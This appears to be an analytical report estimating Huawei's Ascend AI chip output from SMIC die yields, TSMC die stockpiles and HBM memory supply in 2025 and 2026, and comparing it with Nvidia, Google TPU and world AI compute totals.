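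SMIC did supply some dies, so Huawei should have finished 2025 with a surplus if the larger count is right. That agrees with Patel and colleagues, who expected in September 2025 that the TSMC dies would run out within nine months and that Huawei would run short of memory first.

### From SMIC wafers to Ascends

According to a source cited by CSIS, a SMIC wafer of 910B dies holds about 80 candidates, matching the formula for candidate dies. About 16 of them, or 20%, are fully functional, an unknown number work at reduced performance, and the rest are dead. CSIS adds that Huawei's customers, unlike Nvidia's, have little interest in the weaker chips.

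The table shows what 10,000 wafers a month, or 800,000 candidate dies, would produce at the three yields that sources have reported. It assumes that all the good dies go into 910Cs and that memory is plentiful.

| Die yield | Good dies per month | 910Cs per month | 910Cs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160,000 | 60,000 | 720,000 |
| 30% | 240,000 | 90,000 | 1.08 million |
| 40% | 320,000 | 120,000 | 1.44 million |

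Dies that work at reduced performance could add a lot to supply, but their share depends on how much of each die Huawei can switch off. CSET measured the 2019 chip and found that its 32 cores took up 40% of the area. A full-die yield of 20% means an average of 1.6 defects per die. If the 910B's cores take up the same share of its area, about 1 of those defects falls outside the cores and is fatal. About 38% of dies would then have no fatal defect, and nearly all of those would have at least 20 working cores. Huawei could sell about 30 dies per wafer, compared with 16 if it sold only perfect ones.

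Rounding up, suppose that another 20% of the candidates are salvageable and that Huawei sells them as 910B3s, with the same 75% packaging yield. The 10,000 wafers would then produce 60,000 910Cs and 120,000 910B3s a month. The number of accelerators would triple, but computing power would rise by only about 80%, from 46,000 H100e to 84,000, because a 910B3 has less than half the computing power of a 910C.

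It is unclear whether customers reject these weaker dies. Huawei evidently sold 20-core grades, since CSET found them in server documents, and Tom's Hardware says most Ascends ship with some compute units disabled because of low yields. CSIS's account makes more sense for 2025, when Huawei was moving to the 910C and memory was becoming scarce. A 910B3 needs four stacks of memory, as many as a 910B1. The 910B4 needs only two, so Huawei could use less memory by selling poor dies as 910B4s.

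### Which yield did each source mean?

CSIS defines yield most clearly. Its 20% figure counts dies with no defects, or none that affect performance, and excludes dies that work at reduced performance. This is close to a full-die yield, although a die with one bad core might count if the product needs only 24 cores.

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield had reached nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier, and that Ascend production had become profitable for the first time. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C Takes on NVIDIA as China’s AI Race Heats Up* (2025) repeats these figures without defining the yield. CSIS's sources said the newspaper was wrong and the true figure was still 20%. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may also have been counting dies with reduced performance.

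That suggestion fits the numbers in the example above, where a full-die yield of 20% came with a sellable yield of 38%, so both reports could describe the same wafers. The reference to profit also fits, because a company working out whether a production line makes money would naturally count everything it can sell. But the explanation requires the company to be selling the weaker dies, and CSIS says few customers want them.

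The match is less exact if defects cluster. CSIS puts SMIC's yield for Huawei's much smaller phone chips at 50% to 70%. If a phone die covers about 1 cm², evenly scattered defects that leave 20% of Ascend dies perfect should leave 79% of phone dies perfect, which is above that range. With heavy clustering, a phone yield of 60% corresponds to an Ascend yield of 18%, close to CSIS's figure. The same clustering would lower the sellable yield in the example from 38% to about 29%, well below 40%. Systematic faults on the phone chips could also explain their low yield, so this evidence weakens CSIS's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

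Mizuho Securities' estimate is the hardest to interpret because it may or may not include packaging losses. TechNode reports that Mizuho put the 910C's yield at around 30% and blamed the older lithography that SMIC has to use, which suggests that Mizuho meant die yield. But the 910C is a finished package, so the 30% could also be a die yield of 40% multiplied by a packaging yield of 75%. If Mizuho's figure already includes packaging losses, deducting them again would cut the estimated output of 10,000 wafers a month from 120,000 910Cs to 90,000.

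Total computing power depends more on whether Huawei can sell the weaker dies than on how a 40% yield is defined. If all of that 40% of dies are good enough for 910Cs, 10,000 wafers a month give about 92,000 H100e. If half are weaker and Huawei sells those as 910B3s, the total is 84,000. If it can't sell them, the total is 46,000.

### How many wafers can SMIC spare?

CSIS put SMIC's output of 7 nm wafers at 20,000 a month in early 2025 and said the company aimed for 50,000 by the end of the year. SMIC already had enough lithography machines but had lacked American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting layers. CSIS's sources said it had obtained these tools from two other Chinese chip companies, SiEn and Pensun, and from a Huawei factory. Better inspection should also raise the yield, so output of good dies could grow faster than output of wafers.

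Patel and colleagues similarly forecast 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 for 7 nm and finer processes, and called the forecast conservative. They expected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce, citing Wccftech, described 50,000 as SMIC's output in March 2025. That matches CSIS's target for the end of the year, so using it for the whole of 2025 would overstate production. A less optimistic source in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* said the quality and quantity of SMIC's advanced output were still the main bottleneck.

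Most of this capacity was not available for Ascends because SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors and chips for other customers. Patel and colleagues say that a relatively low share went to Ascends because small phone dies yield better and made more business sense. They argue that Huawei could increase that share, since other Chinese phone makers can still get their processors from TSMC.

CSIS calculates that 50,000 wafers a month would hold 4 million dies, of which 800,000 would be fully functional, enough for 400,000 910Cs. Its estimate of packaging losses reduces that to 300,000 a month, or 3.6 million a year. The calculation is sound, but it applies only if SMIC makes 50,000 wafers a month, a rate it hoped to reach at the end of 2025, and uses them all for Ascends. CSIS considers the second condition unlikely.

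Patel and colleagues probably meant "per year" when they wrote that at most 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month". That many wafers hold only 1.6 million candidate dies, including unusable ones. At yields of 20% to 40%, they would give 320,000 to 640,000 good dies a month, or 3.8 million to 7.7 million a year.

Their other claims are more plausible when read as annual figures. They say SMIC could make more than a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. At a 40% yield, a million dies a year would take about 2,600 wafers a month, or 6% of a monthly capacity of 45,000 wafers. At a 20% yield, the share would be 12%. They also say all of SMIC's advanced capacity could produce tens of millions of dies a year. At 45,000 wafers a month, a 23% yield would be enough for 10 million.

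Their forecast of SMIC's production in 2025 is harder to accept. They expected SMIC to make the dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, about 2.5 million dies in all, though Huawei would lack the memory to finish every chip. At CSIS's figure of 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed 13,000 wafers a month, which was most of its capacity at the start of the year. Even at a 40% yield, it would have needed 6,500. The forecast might include TSMC's dies by mistake.

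### Why estimates for 2025 ran from 200,000 to 805,000

Estimates for the 910B already varied widely for 2024. Epoch AI lists about 400,000 from the Chinese news site 36kr and 450,000 from both SemiAnalysis and the research firm Bernstein, while the Financial Times reported only 200,000. That lower figure would make sense if the newspaper's sources knew about SMIC's production but not TSMC's. At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC could have made 200,000 910B dies from about 1,000 wafers a month. But nothing published confirms that the sources counted only SMIC's dies.

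The US Commerce Department gave the lowest estimate for 2025, at 200,000 chips. Rhodium Group describes that figure as internal US government sources' assessment of Huawei's production capacity, and says that others reached 700,000 or more by including the dies from TSMC. Epoch AI similarly suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Patel and colleagues say the figure is far too low, mainly because SMIC could exceed it with a small share of its capacity.

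Their argument shows what SMIC could have made, which may be more than it did. To produce 200,000 910Cs, Huawei needs about 533,000 good dies. At a 20% yield, that takes roughly 2,800 wafers a month, or 14% of the capacity that CSIS reported for early 2025. That share is consistent with Patel and colleagues' remark that SMIC gave Ascends a relatively low priority. An estimate of 200,000 910Cs for domestic production is reasonable.

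It is even compatible with their total of 805,000, although the two estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four. Their shipments for 2024 and 2025 used about 2.48 million dies. If SMIC supplied 533,000 of them, the other 1.95 million had to come from TSMC, which is just within CSIS's count of more than 2 million.

Differences in the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs explain much of the remaining disagreement. The table compares estimates that separate the two chips, counting each 910B as 0.35 H100e and each 910C as 0.77 H100e, the values implied by Epoch AI's totals. The Financial Times' figures are Huawei's reported plan at the start of the year, not an estimate of what it made.

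| Source | 910Bs | 910Cs | Total chips | Compute dies | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | 300,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 0.50 million | 180,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million | 390,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1.40 million | 530,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million | 560,000 |

Patel and colleagues' total is only 15% higher than Bernstein's, but it represents over 40% more computing power because more of the chips are 910Cs. Mizuho forecast 700,000 Ascends, including an older model, but TechNode's account doesn't break down the total by model, so it can't be confidently converted to computing power. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs, half of Epoch AI's figure.

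Epoch AI adopted a figure for the 910C close to that of Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis because their work was far more detailed than the other estimates, which are known only from press reports. That is a fair reason to prefer their figure, but it means Epoch AI's estimate doesn't independently confirm theirs, and an error in their split would carry over to Epoch AI's total. A range of 700,000 to 800,000 chips is well supported. Their total computing power is less certain, at perhaps 400,000 to 560,000 H100e.

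Some press accounts add to the confusion by calling dies chips. In its headline, Tom's Hardware calls CSIS's 2 million dies 2 million "AI chips". Notebookcheck writes that Huawei obtained TSMC dies for nearly three million Ascend chips. That would be right if every die went into a 910B, but 2.9 million dies make at most 1.45 million 910Cs, or about 1.09 million after packaging losses. At the rate implied by Patel and colleagues' 2025 estimate, 2.9 million dies would last about 18 months, not the several years suggested by comparing three million "chips" with shipments of 805,000.

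SMIC's yield also affects the two ends of the range differently. Patel and colleagues believe that memory limited Huawei's production in 2025, and that with enough memory the available dies would have made 1.175 million Ascends. On their account, a higher yield at SMIC would have added dies to the stockpile but left shipments at 805,000. If an estimate of what China could make by itself starts from wafers, however, doubling the yield would double the estimate.

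The die bank also makes it risky to infer SMIC's yield from sales. The 805,000 Ascends of 2025 used about 1.9 million dies. If SMIC made only 533,000 of those, an analyst who assumed it made them all would overstate its yield by a factor of 3.5.

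## Huawei's 2026 output: smaller dies and scarce memory

In 2026 Huawei began moving from the Ascend 910C to the Ascend 950. Both have two compute dies, but each die is about 400 mm² in the 950, down from about 665 mm² in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, because its stockpile of TSMC dies was running down and SMIC, which would have to make the replacements, gets low yields on large dies. The smaller die could double the computing power Huawei gets from a SMIC wafer. It probably had a much smaller effect on the number of accelerators Huawei could finish in 2026, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was scarcer than good dies.

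### What the smaller die gains

The formula for candidate dies gives about 80 dies per wafer at 665 mm² and about 143 at 400 mm². The 143 smaller dies cover about 7% more silicon in total than the 80 larger ones.

The table compares the two chips at three defect densities. The lowest is TSMC's 2020 figure for its 5 nm process, while 0.14 corresponds to the 40% yield and 0.24 to the 20% yield reported for SMIC's 910-series dies. It counts only perfect dies and applies CSIS's 75% packaging yield to both chips. A 950 counts as 0.51 H100e and a 910C as 0.79. The 910C's value is slightly higher than in Epoch AI's totals for 2025 because Epoch AI now divides the chip's 16-bit rating by the H100's.

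| Defects per cm² | Die yield, 910C | Die yield, 950 | Packages per wafer, 910C | Packages per wafer, 950 | H100e per wafer, 910C | H100e per wafer, 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 51% | 67% | 15 | 36 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.14 | 39% | 57% | 12 | 31 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.24 | 20% | 38% | 6 | 21 | 5 | 10 |

In every row, the 950's higher yield more than makes up for its smaller die. Each 950 has 36% less rated computing power than a 910C, but a wafer produces 2.3 to 3.4 times as many, so computing power per wafer is 50% higher at the lowest defect density and more than twice as high at the highest. Even with no defects, the 950 would provide 14% more computing power per wafer, because smaller dies fit better at the wafer's edge and the 950 has slightly more computing power per square millimetre.

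Defect clustering and harvesting both reduce the smaller die's advantage. If defects cluster heavily and 20% of the 910C's dies are still perfect, the 950's yield is 29% instead of 38%, and computing power per wafer rises by about 70%. Harvesting recovers a larger share of the large dies than of the small ones. If Huawei could switch off faulty cores on both chips, and cores took up 40% of each die, a wafer at the highest defect density would give at most about 30 usable 910C dies or 80 usable 950 dies.

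The two chips may not have the same defect density either. Epoch AI says SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, its densest process in mass production, and newer processes usually start with more defects. But a wafer of 950s would still hold more computing power than a wafer of 910Cs unless N+3's defect density reached about 0.43 per square centimetre, 1.8 times the highest density in the table.

Neither Huawei nor SMIC has published a yield for the 950. To show how yield falls with area, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Kirin 9020 dies work. The Kirin 9020 is a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor, so this implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, which is close to the table's worst case. In that case, 72% of Kirin dies would be perfect, just above CSIS's range for SMIC's phone chips. CSIS's phone and Ascend yields are therefore nearly compatible even if defects don't cluster much.

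In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire suggests that the 950's lower rating means SMIC struggles to make a chip as powerful as the 910B and 910C, and that TSMC may have made the vast majority of the dies in those chips, or even all of them. The table fits the first suggestion better than the second, because SMIC's yields would give a designer good reason to shrink the die even if SMIC had already made many of the larger ones.

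Smaller dies also mean more packaging work for the same computing power. Supplying a million H100e takes about 1.3 million 910Cs or 2 million 950s, and each package needs its own memory.

### Why more good dies may not mean more Ascends

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that memory would limit Huawei in 2026. By their figures, SMIC could make enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs that year, but Chinese memory makers could supply HBM for only about 300,000. If those figures are right, SMIC's yield could have fallen by 90% without reducing the number of finished chips.

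Huawei had been relying on imported HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese buyers accumulated 13 million foreign stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million. Seven million of Samsung's stacks arrived in the month between the US announcing controls on HBM in December 2024 and enforcing them. The 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if no package failed, or about 1.2 million at CSIS's packaging yield.

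Epoch AI works out how much of this was left for 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and that 80% of packages worked. It then subtracts the memory used in late 2024 and 2025 by 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs:

stacks left = 10.4 million − (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 2.8 million

Those 2.8 million stacks would make 280,000 working 910Cs. Die yield doesn't affect this estimate, but lowering packaging yield from 80% to 75% would cut it to about 215,000. Huawei's share of the stockpile matters more. If Huawei had 70% of it, it had enough memory left for 150,000 chips, and if it had 90%, it had enough for 410,000.

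Epoch AI raises its figure to 430,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled HBM in place of some of its stockpile in 2025. It estimates the amount smuggled from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues believed that this route had closed by September 2025, though they allowed for others. The assumed price may also be too low. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) cites sources who say that grey-market HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay. If the distributors charged $30 per gigabyte, the same revenue would mean half as much memory, and the smuggled HBM would have saved enough of the stockpile for 75,000 chips instead of 150,000.

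### Epoch AI's 1.5 million units

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same compute dies. Huawei aims the 950PR at prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the prompt before answering. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of memory. The 950DT has faster memory, and Huawei intends it for training models and generating answers.

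Epoch AI makes its 2026 estimate by matching each chip to the memory it can use. The last column uses the ratings of 0.51 and 0.79 H100e.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
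| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The estimate for accelerators using Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was expected to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches those rates only at the end of each year, and that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator. Most of the new capacity therefore comes too late for chips finished in 2026. Without these two assumptions, the estimate of 240,000 950DTs would be about four times as high, at nearly a million, which is a far bigger change than any plausible correction to die yield would make.

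Epoch AI assumes that Huawei ships the 950DT with 96 GB of memory, in stacks of eight memory dies, because CXMT is unlikely to be mass-producing the twelve-die stacks needed for the 144 GB version. If Huawei used twelve-die stacks, the same number of memory dies would be enough for only 160,000 chips.

Making all the dies for 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs would not take much of SMIC's capacity. It would take about 10,000 wafers a month at the highest defect density in the first table, and about 6,000 at the middle density. Patel and colleagues forecast 60,000 a month for SMIC in 2026. Any TSMC dies left in Huawei's stockpile would reduce the number of wafers needed.

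### From 300,000 to 1.5 million

Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to support 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, and said Huawei could not make even a million Ascends without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's total is five or six times their range, although the two sources nearly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can support.

That agreement is partly luck. Patel and colleagues assumed about 2 million Chinese memory stacks and eight stacks per chip. Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs need four stacks each, or about 1.2 million in total, including those lost in packaging. Epoch AI also assumes that a quarter of CXMT's output goes to Huawei's Chinese competitors.

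The 750,000 950PRs account for about three-fifths of the difference between the forecasts. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but judged it unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. Huawei used it in the 950PR, which is designed for the stage least affected by slower memory, and kept HBM for the 950DT. Most of the remaining difference comes from foreign HBM, which Patel and colleagues expected to run out by the end of 2025.

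Counting in H100e makes this solution look better than it is, because H100e doesn't measure memory. The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, half as much as the 910C and 40% as much as the 950DT. It makes up half of the units in Epoch AI's estimate and 43% of their rated computing power, but only 31% of their memory bandwidth.

Whether the 950PR avoids HBM is uncertain. Reuters reports that Huawei describes the chip's memory as its own type of HBM, called HiBL 1.0, without saying who makes it or how. Epoch AI infers that the memory isn't HBM because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows it too far from the compute dies. Epoch AI thinks it resembles LPDDR, the cheaper kind used in phones, which CXMT already made in large quantities, but says CXMT may have designed something between LPDDR and HBM for Huawei.

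Prices are only weak evidence on this point. Between January and September 2026, the price of the 950PR rose about 30%, to more than 80,000 yuan, while that of the 910C, which certainly uses HBM, rose about 22%. Reuters' sources blame HBM costs for the increases across Chinese accelerators. But a chip without HBM could also have become more expensive if buyers who couldn't get a 910C wanted it instead. If the 950PR uses HBM made by CXMT, Epoch AI's figures of 750,000 950PRs and 240,000 950DTs depend on the same scarce supply and can't both be right.

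### A plan for 1.6 million dies

Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, from September 2025, reports that Huawei planned to produce as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. That looks like confirmation of 1.5 million units, but the two numbers count different things. The plan was for 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four:

600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1.6 million dies

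The plan was therefore for 700,000 accelerators, less than half of Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million, which contain 3 million dies. The gap in silicon area is narrower because most of the dies in Epoch AI's total are the new, smaller 400 mm² ones.

The 1.6 million also includes dies that Huawei already had in inventory, so it is not an estimate of what SMIC would make in 2026. Bloomberg's sources called Chinese production yields "underwhelming" and gave no figure. They also said that the difficulty of joining two dies in one package partly explained the shortage of 910Cs.

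Huawei's plans seem to have grown since then. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. That figure supports Epoch AI's total, but less than an independent count would, because half of the total, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from a reported shipping plan.

### What Huawei said in the autumn

Remarks by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, in September 2026 make 1.5 million look high. He was answering journalists' questions during the company's annual conference in Shanghai, which 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026) dates to 17 September. In the transcript in 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*, Xu said that there were not many 950PRs on the market. He said that systems built from the 950DT were still being tested, and that he expected to supply them in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

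If none of the 320,000 950DTs reach customers in 2026, Epoch AI's total falls to 1.18 million units and about 720,000 H100e. If Huawei also ships only half of the planned 950PRs, the total falls to 805,000 units and about 530,000 H100e, meaning no growth over Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. This reading is pessimistic because Xu was talking about supply to customers, and Huawei may have made many chips that it had not yet installed. He also said that a cluster of 256,000 cards was being deployed and tested. If Huawei fills it with 950DTs, the cluster will use 80% of the 320,000.

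Other reports suggest larger volumes. 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* says that 950 systems had begun commercial use at scale, which is hard to reconcile with Xu's more specific account. It also says that an unnamed Chinese supplier might ship more than a million accelerator cards in 2026. Huawei is the obvious candidate, since the research firm IDC counted 812,000 Huawei cards shipped in China in 2025 and only about 265,000 from the next largest Chinese maker. IDC's count also supports the estimates of 800,000 and 805,000 Ascends for 2025. A 2026 total somewhat above a million seems more likely than the full 1.5 million.

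There are clearer signs that Huawei made the 910C in volume. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 large systems built from the chip. If each has 384 chips, as Huawei's standard system does, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the chip had sold out there by late August, which is what one would expect if Huawei had no further supply of suitable HBM coming.

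In his most quoted remark, Xu said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the data Huawei could collect. This is little help in estimating Huawei's volume, because he gave no market share and Nvidia was selling very little there. 虎嗅网 reports that licensed H200 sales brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-center revenue for the quarter to July 2026. At the reported price of about $27,000, that is at most 33,000 chips.

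Memory may not have been Huawei's only constraint by then. In late September, when asked how Huawei divides its supply between phones and AI, Yu Chengdong, another senior executive, said that China's advanced chip capacity could not keep up with demand. This conflicts with Patel and colleagues' forecast that SMIC would no longer hold Huawei back. The estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 wafers a month could still be right, because phones and other companies' AI chips use the same capacity, and SMIC may be able to run only part of it on N+3. If Huawei cannot get enough wafers, a higher die yield would immediately let it make more 950PRs, since their memory seems easier to obtain. It could make more 950DTs only if it also found more HBM.

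### Against Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 23 million H100s (H100e). Huawei's 880,000 H100e would be less than 4% of that, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty. Even if Epoch AI had underestimated every Ascend model by half, Huawei would produce under 8% as much computing power as Nvidia.

In December 2025, McGuire tested the comparison by assuming deliberately high production figures for Huawei. He argues for keeping US export controls, so these generous assumptions worked against his own case. He assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and found that it would still produce only 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's computing power in those years, though a later passage puts the 2026 share at about 5%. The share falls while Huawei's output grows because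 Nvidia makes more chips each year and each new generation is much faster.

McGuire described his 2025 figure of 800,000 as double the highest public estimates, but Patel and colleagues had already published 805,000. He cites their firm's estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, which resembles their forecast for 2026. His 2026 assumption of one million 910Cs and one million 950s is still generous. It equals about 1.3 million H100e, almost 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei and about 5.6% of Epoch AI's total for Nvidia.

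### When die yield starts to matter again

After 2026 the foreign stockpile should be gone, and Huawei will depend on Chinese memory and whatever it can smuggle. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times that much HBM would raise the figure to about 11 million, which Epoch AI considers implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. Its much rougher estimate for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100e, if China expands its memory production very quickly.

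As memory becomes easier to get, logic dies become a more serious limit. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970 in 2028. According to 腾讯科技, Huawei has moved the first 960 forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. SMIC's next process is expected to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so Epoch AI concludes that most of the improvement must come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies would lose some of the yield Huawei gained with the 950. More dies per package would require more wafers and waste more silicon whenever a package failed.

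Huawei intends to stack logic dies in its Ascends from 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking could make die yield more important than it has been for any previous Ascend. If Huawei bonds whole wafers before cutting them into dies, it can't choose which dies to pair, and a stack works only if both layers work. At the defect density in Epoch AI's Kirin example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, compared with 12% of stacks of two 400 mm² dies and about 1% of stacks of two 800 mm² dies. Bonding only dies that have passed their tests would avoid most of that loss, and Epoch AI notes that US export controls don't cover the machines for doing so.

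## The world's compute stock: which assumptions move the total

The estimate of Huawei's output is the most sensitive to die yield, but its Ascend chips supplied only about 4% of the computing power that chip designers sold in 2025. Nvidia supplied about 65%, and analysts estimate its sales from revenue and prices. A large error in the assumed yield can therefore greatly change estimates of China's chip industry while barely changing the world total.

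Epoch AI estimates that cumulative sales reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Its January 2026 data show about 7 million sold before 2025, so new chips added about 13 million H100e in 2025 and roughly tripled the stock.

### How the total is built

Epoch AI estimates each designer's sales separately, multiplies the number of chips by their H100e rating, and adds the results. The table covers January to September 2025, the last period for which Epoch AI's January data are complete for every large designer. The sums and shares are this report's own calculations from those data, with a later correction for Amazon's Trainium chips.

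| Designer | H100e sold | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 5.97 million | 65% | Revenue and estimated prices |
| Google | 1.86 million | 20% | Spending with Broadcom and estimated prices |
| Amazon | 0.52 million | 6% | A total that Amazon disclosed |
| AMD | 0.47 million | 5% | Revenue and estimated prices |
| Huawei | 0.40 million | 4% | Other analysts' counts |
| Cambricon | 0.02 million | under 1% | Units in its annual report |

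Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, has the most exact count and the least effect on the total. According to its annual report, it sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices, leaving 110,232 Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main accelerator. The chip's performance rating is much less certain than the count. Epoch AI uses an 8-bit figure that makes each chip 0.26 H100e, while the 16-bit figure in other reports would make it about 0.35.

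The total leaves out the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, Intel's Gaudi, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks these probably add up to less than 10% of the world's stock, but admits its research on most of them was shallow. Even 5% would be more than all the compute Huawei sold in 2025.

### Growth in 2026

Juniewicz and You (October 2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia's H100 met the demand that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recognised any Rubin sales by the end of July.

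Epoch AI's January data had shown faster growth, 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. That trend line started in 2022, so it included the surge of 2023.

If 2026 sales are 2.5 times those of 2025, designers will sell about 33 million H100e and cumulative sales will pass 50 million. This extrapolation is rough, but it fits Epoch AI's separate expectation that Nvidia alone will make 23 million H100e in 2026.

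Google's TPU supply has grown faster than the trend. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Total computing power shipped grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips were more powerful. An analyst who assumed the same computing power per chip as in the second quarter would have estimated only about 1.65 million H100e.

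Given the new figures, a total nearer 3 million TPUs for the year also looks more likely than JPMorgan's forecast of 3.7 million. Broadcom shipped about 1.7 million in the first nine months, based partly on Epoch AI's figure of 441,000 for the first quarter and the roughly 485,000 implied for the second. Reaching the forecast would take almost 2 million more in the last quarter, including MediaTek's.

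### How uncertain is the world total?

Epoch AI runs Monte Carlo simulations for Nvidia, Google and AMD. Each run draws a random value for every uncertain input, such as the price of a B200 or the H100's share of revenue, from a range Epoch AI considers plausible, then calculates how many chips those values imply. The median result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles bound a 90% interval.

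Epoch AI says most of its intervals span about a factor of two. Nvidia's are narrower: for the third quarter of 2025, the median estimate for the B300 is 541,000 chips, with an interval of 461,000 to 638,000. The interval for the TPU v7, which was just entering production, is 24,000 to 78,000. The estimate for Huawei in 2025 is 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000, but Epoch AI calls the unit ranges behind its Huawei figures "relatively unprincipled" because it has no revenue model for the company.

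The world figures have no interval, and adding up the individual intervals doesn't give a valid one. The true total would be as low as the sum of the lower ends only if every estimate were far too high at the same time. How much the errors cancel depends on whether they have common causes.

The next table combines the intervals for the third quarter of 2025 under three assumptions about those causes. These original calculations exclude Amazon because the January data include no interval for it. The other designers' medians add up to 3.5 million H100e.

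| Relationship between the errors | Interval around 3.5 million H100e |
|---|---|
| Every chip's error is independent | −8% to +10% |
| Errors move together within a designer but not between designers | −12% to +14% |
| All errors go in the same direction | −19% to +22% |

The middle assumption is the most realistic. If Epoch AI has misjudged how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from server parts, all of its Nvidia prices will be off in the same direction, but its estimate of Broadcom's margin won't be affected. Such an interval is still too narrow if an input's true value lies outside the range Epoch AI allowed for it.

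### What a 10% error does

The sensitivity table shows the effect of setting one assumption 10% too low, for example using a die yield of 63% when the true figure is 70%. For product mix, the error is assigning 10% of a company's revenue, or 10% of Huawei's dies, to a weaker product. The percentages are original calculations that use the designers' shares from January to September 2025 and leave the estimates for Amazon, AMD and Cambricon unchanged. The Huawei column is for a forecast that starts from wafers and assumes enough memory and packaging for every good die.

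| Assumption set 10% too low | Nvidia, from revenue | TPUs, from spending | Huawei, from wafers | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 0 | −2% | −10% | −1% |
| Packaging yield | 0 | −9% | −10% | −2% |
| Product mix | −4% | −7% | −1% | −4% |
| Price per chip | +11% | +11% | 0 | +9% |
| Broadcom's margin | 0 | +14% | 0 | +3% |
| Rated performance | −10% | −10% | −10% | −9% |

The Nvidia calculation doesn't use die yield, because revenue divided by price already gives the number of working chips sold. Yield affects the TPU estimate only through production cost, and logic dies make up about 16% of that cost. A 10% change in yield changes the Huawei forecast by 10%, but has no effect if memory supply limits production, as Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis believed it did in 2025.

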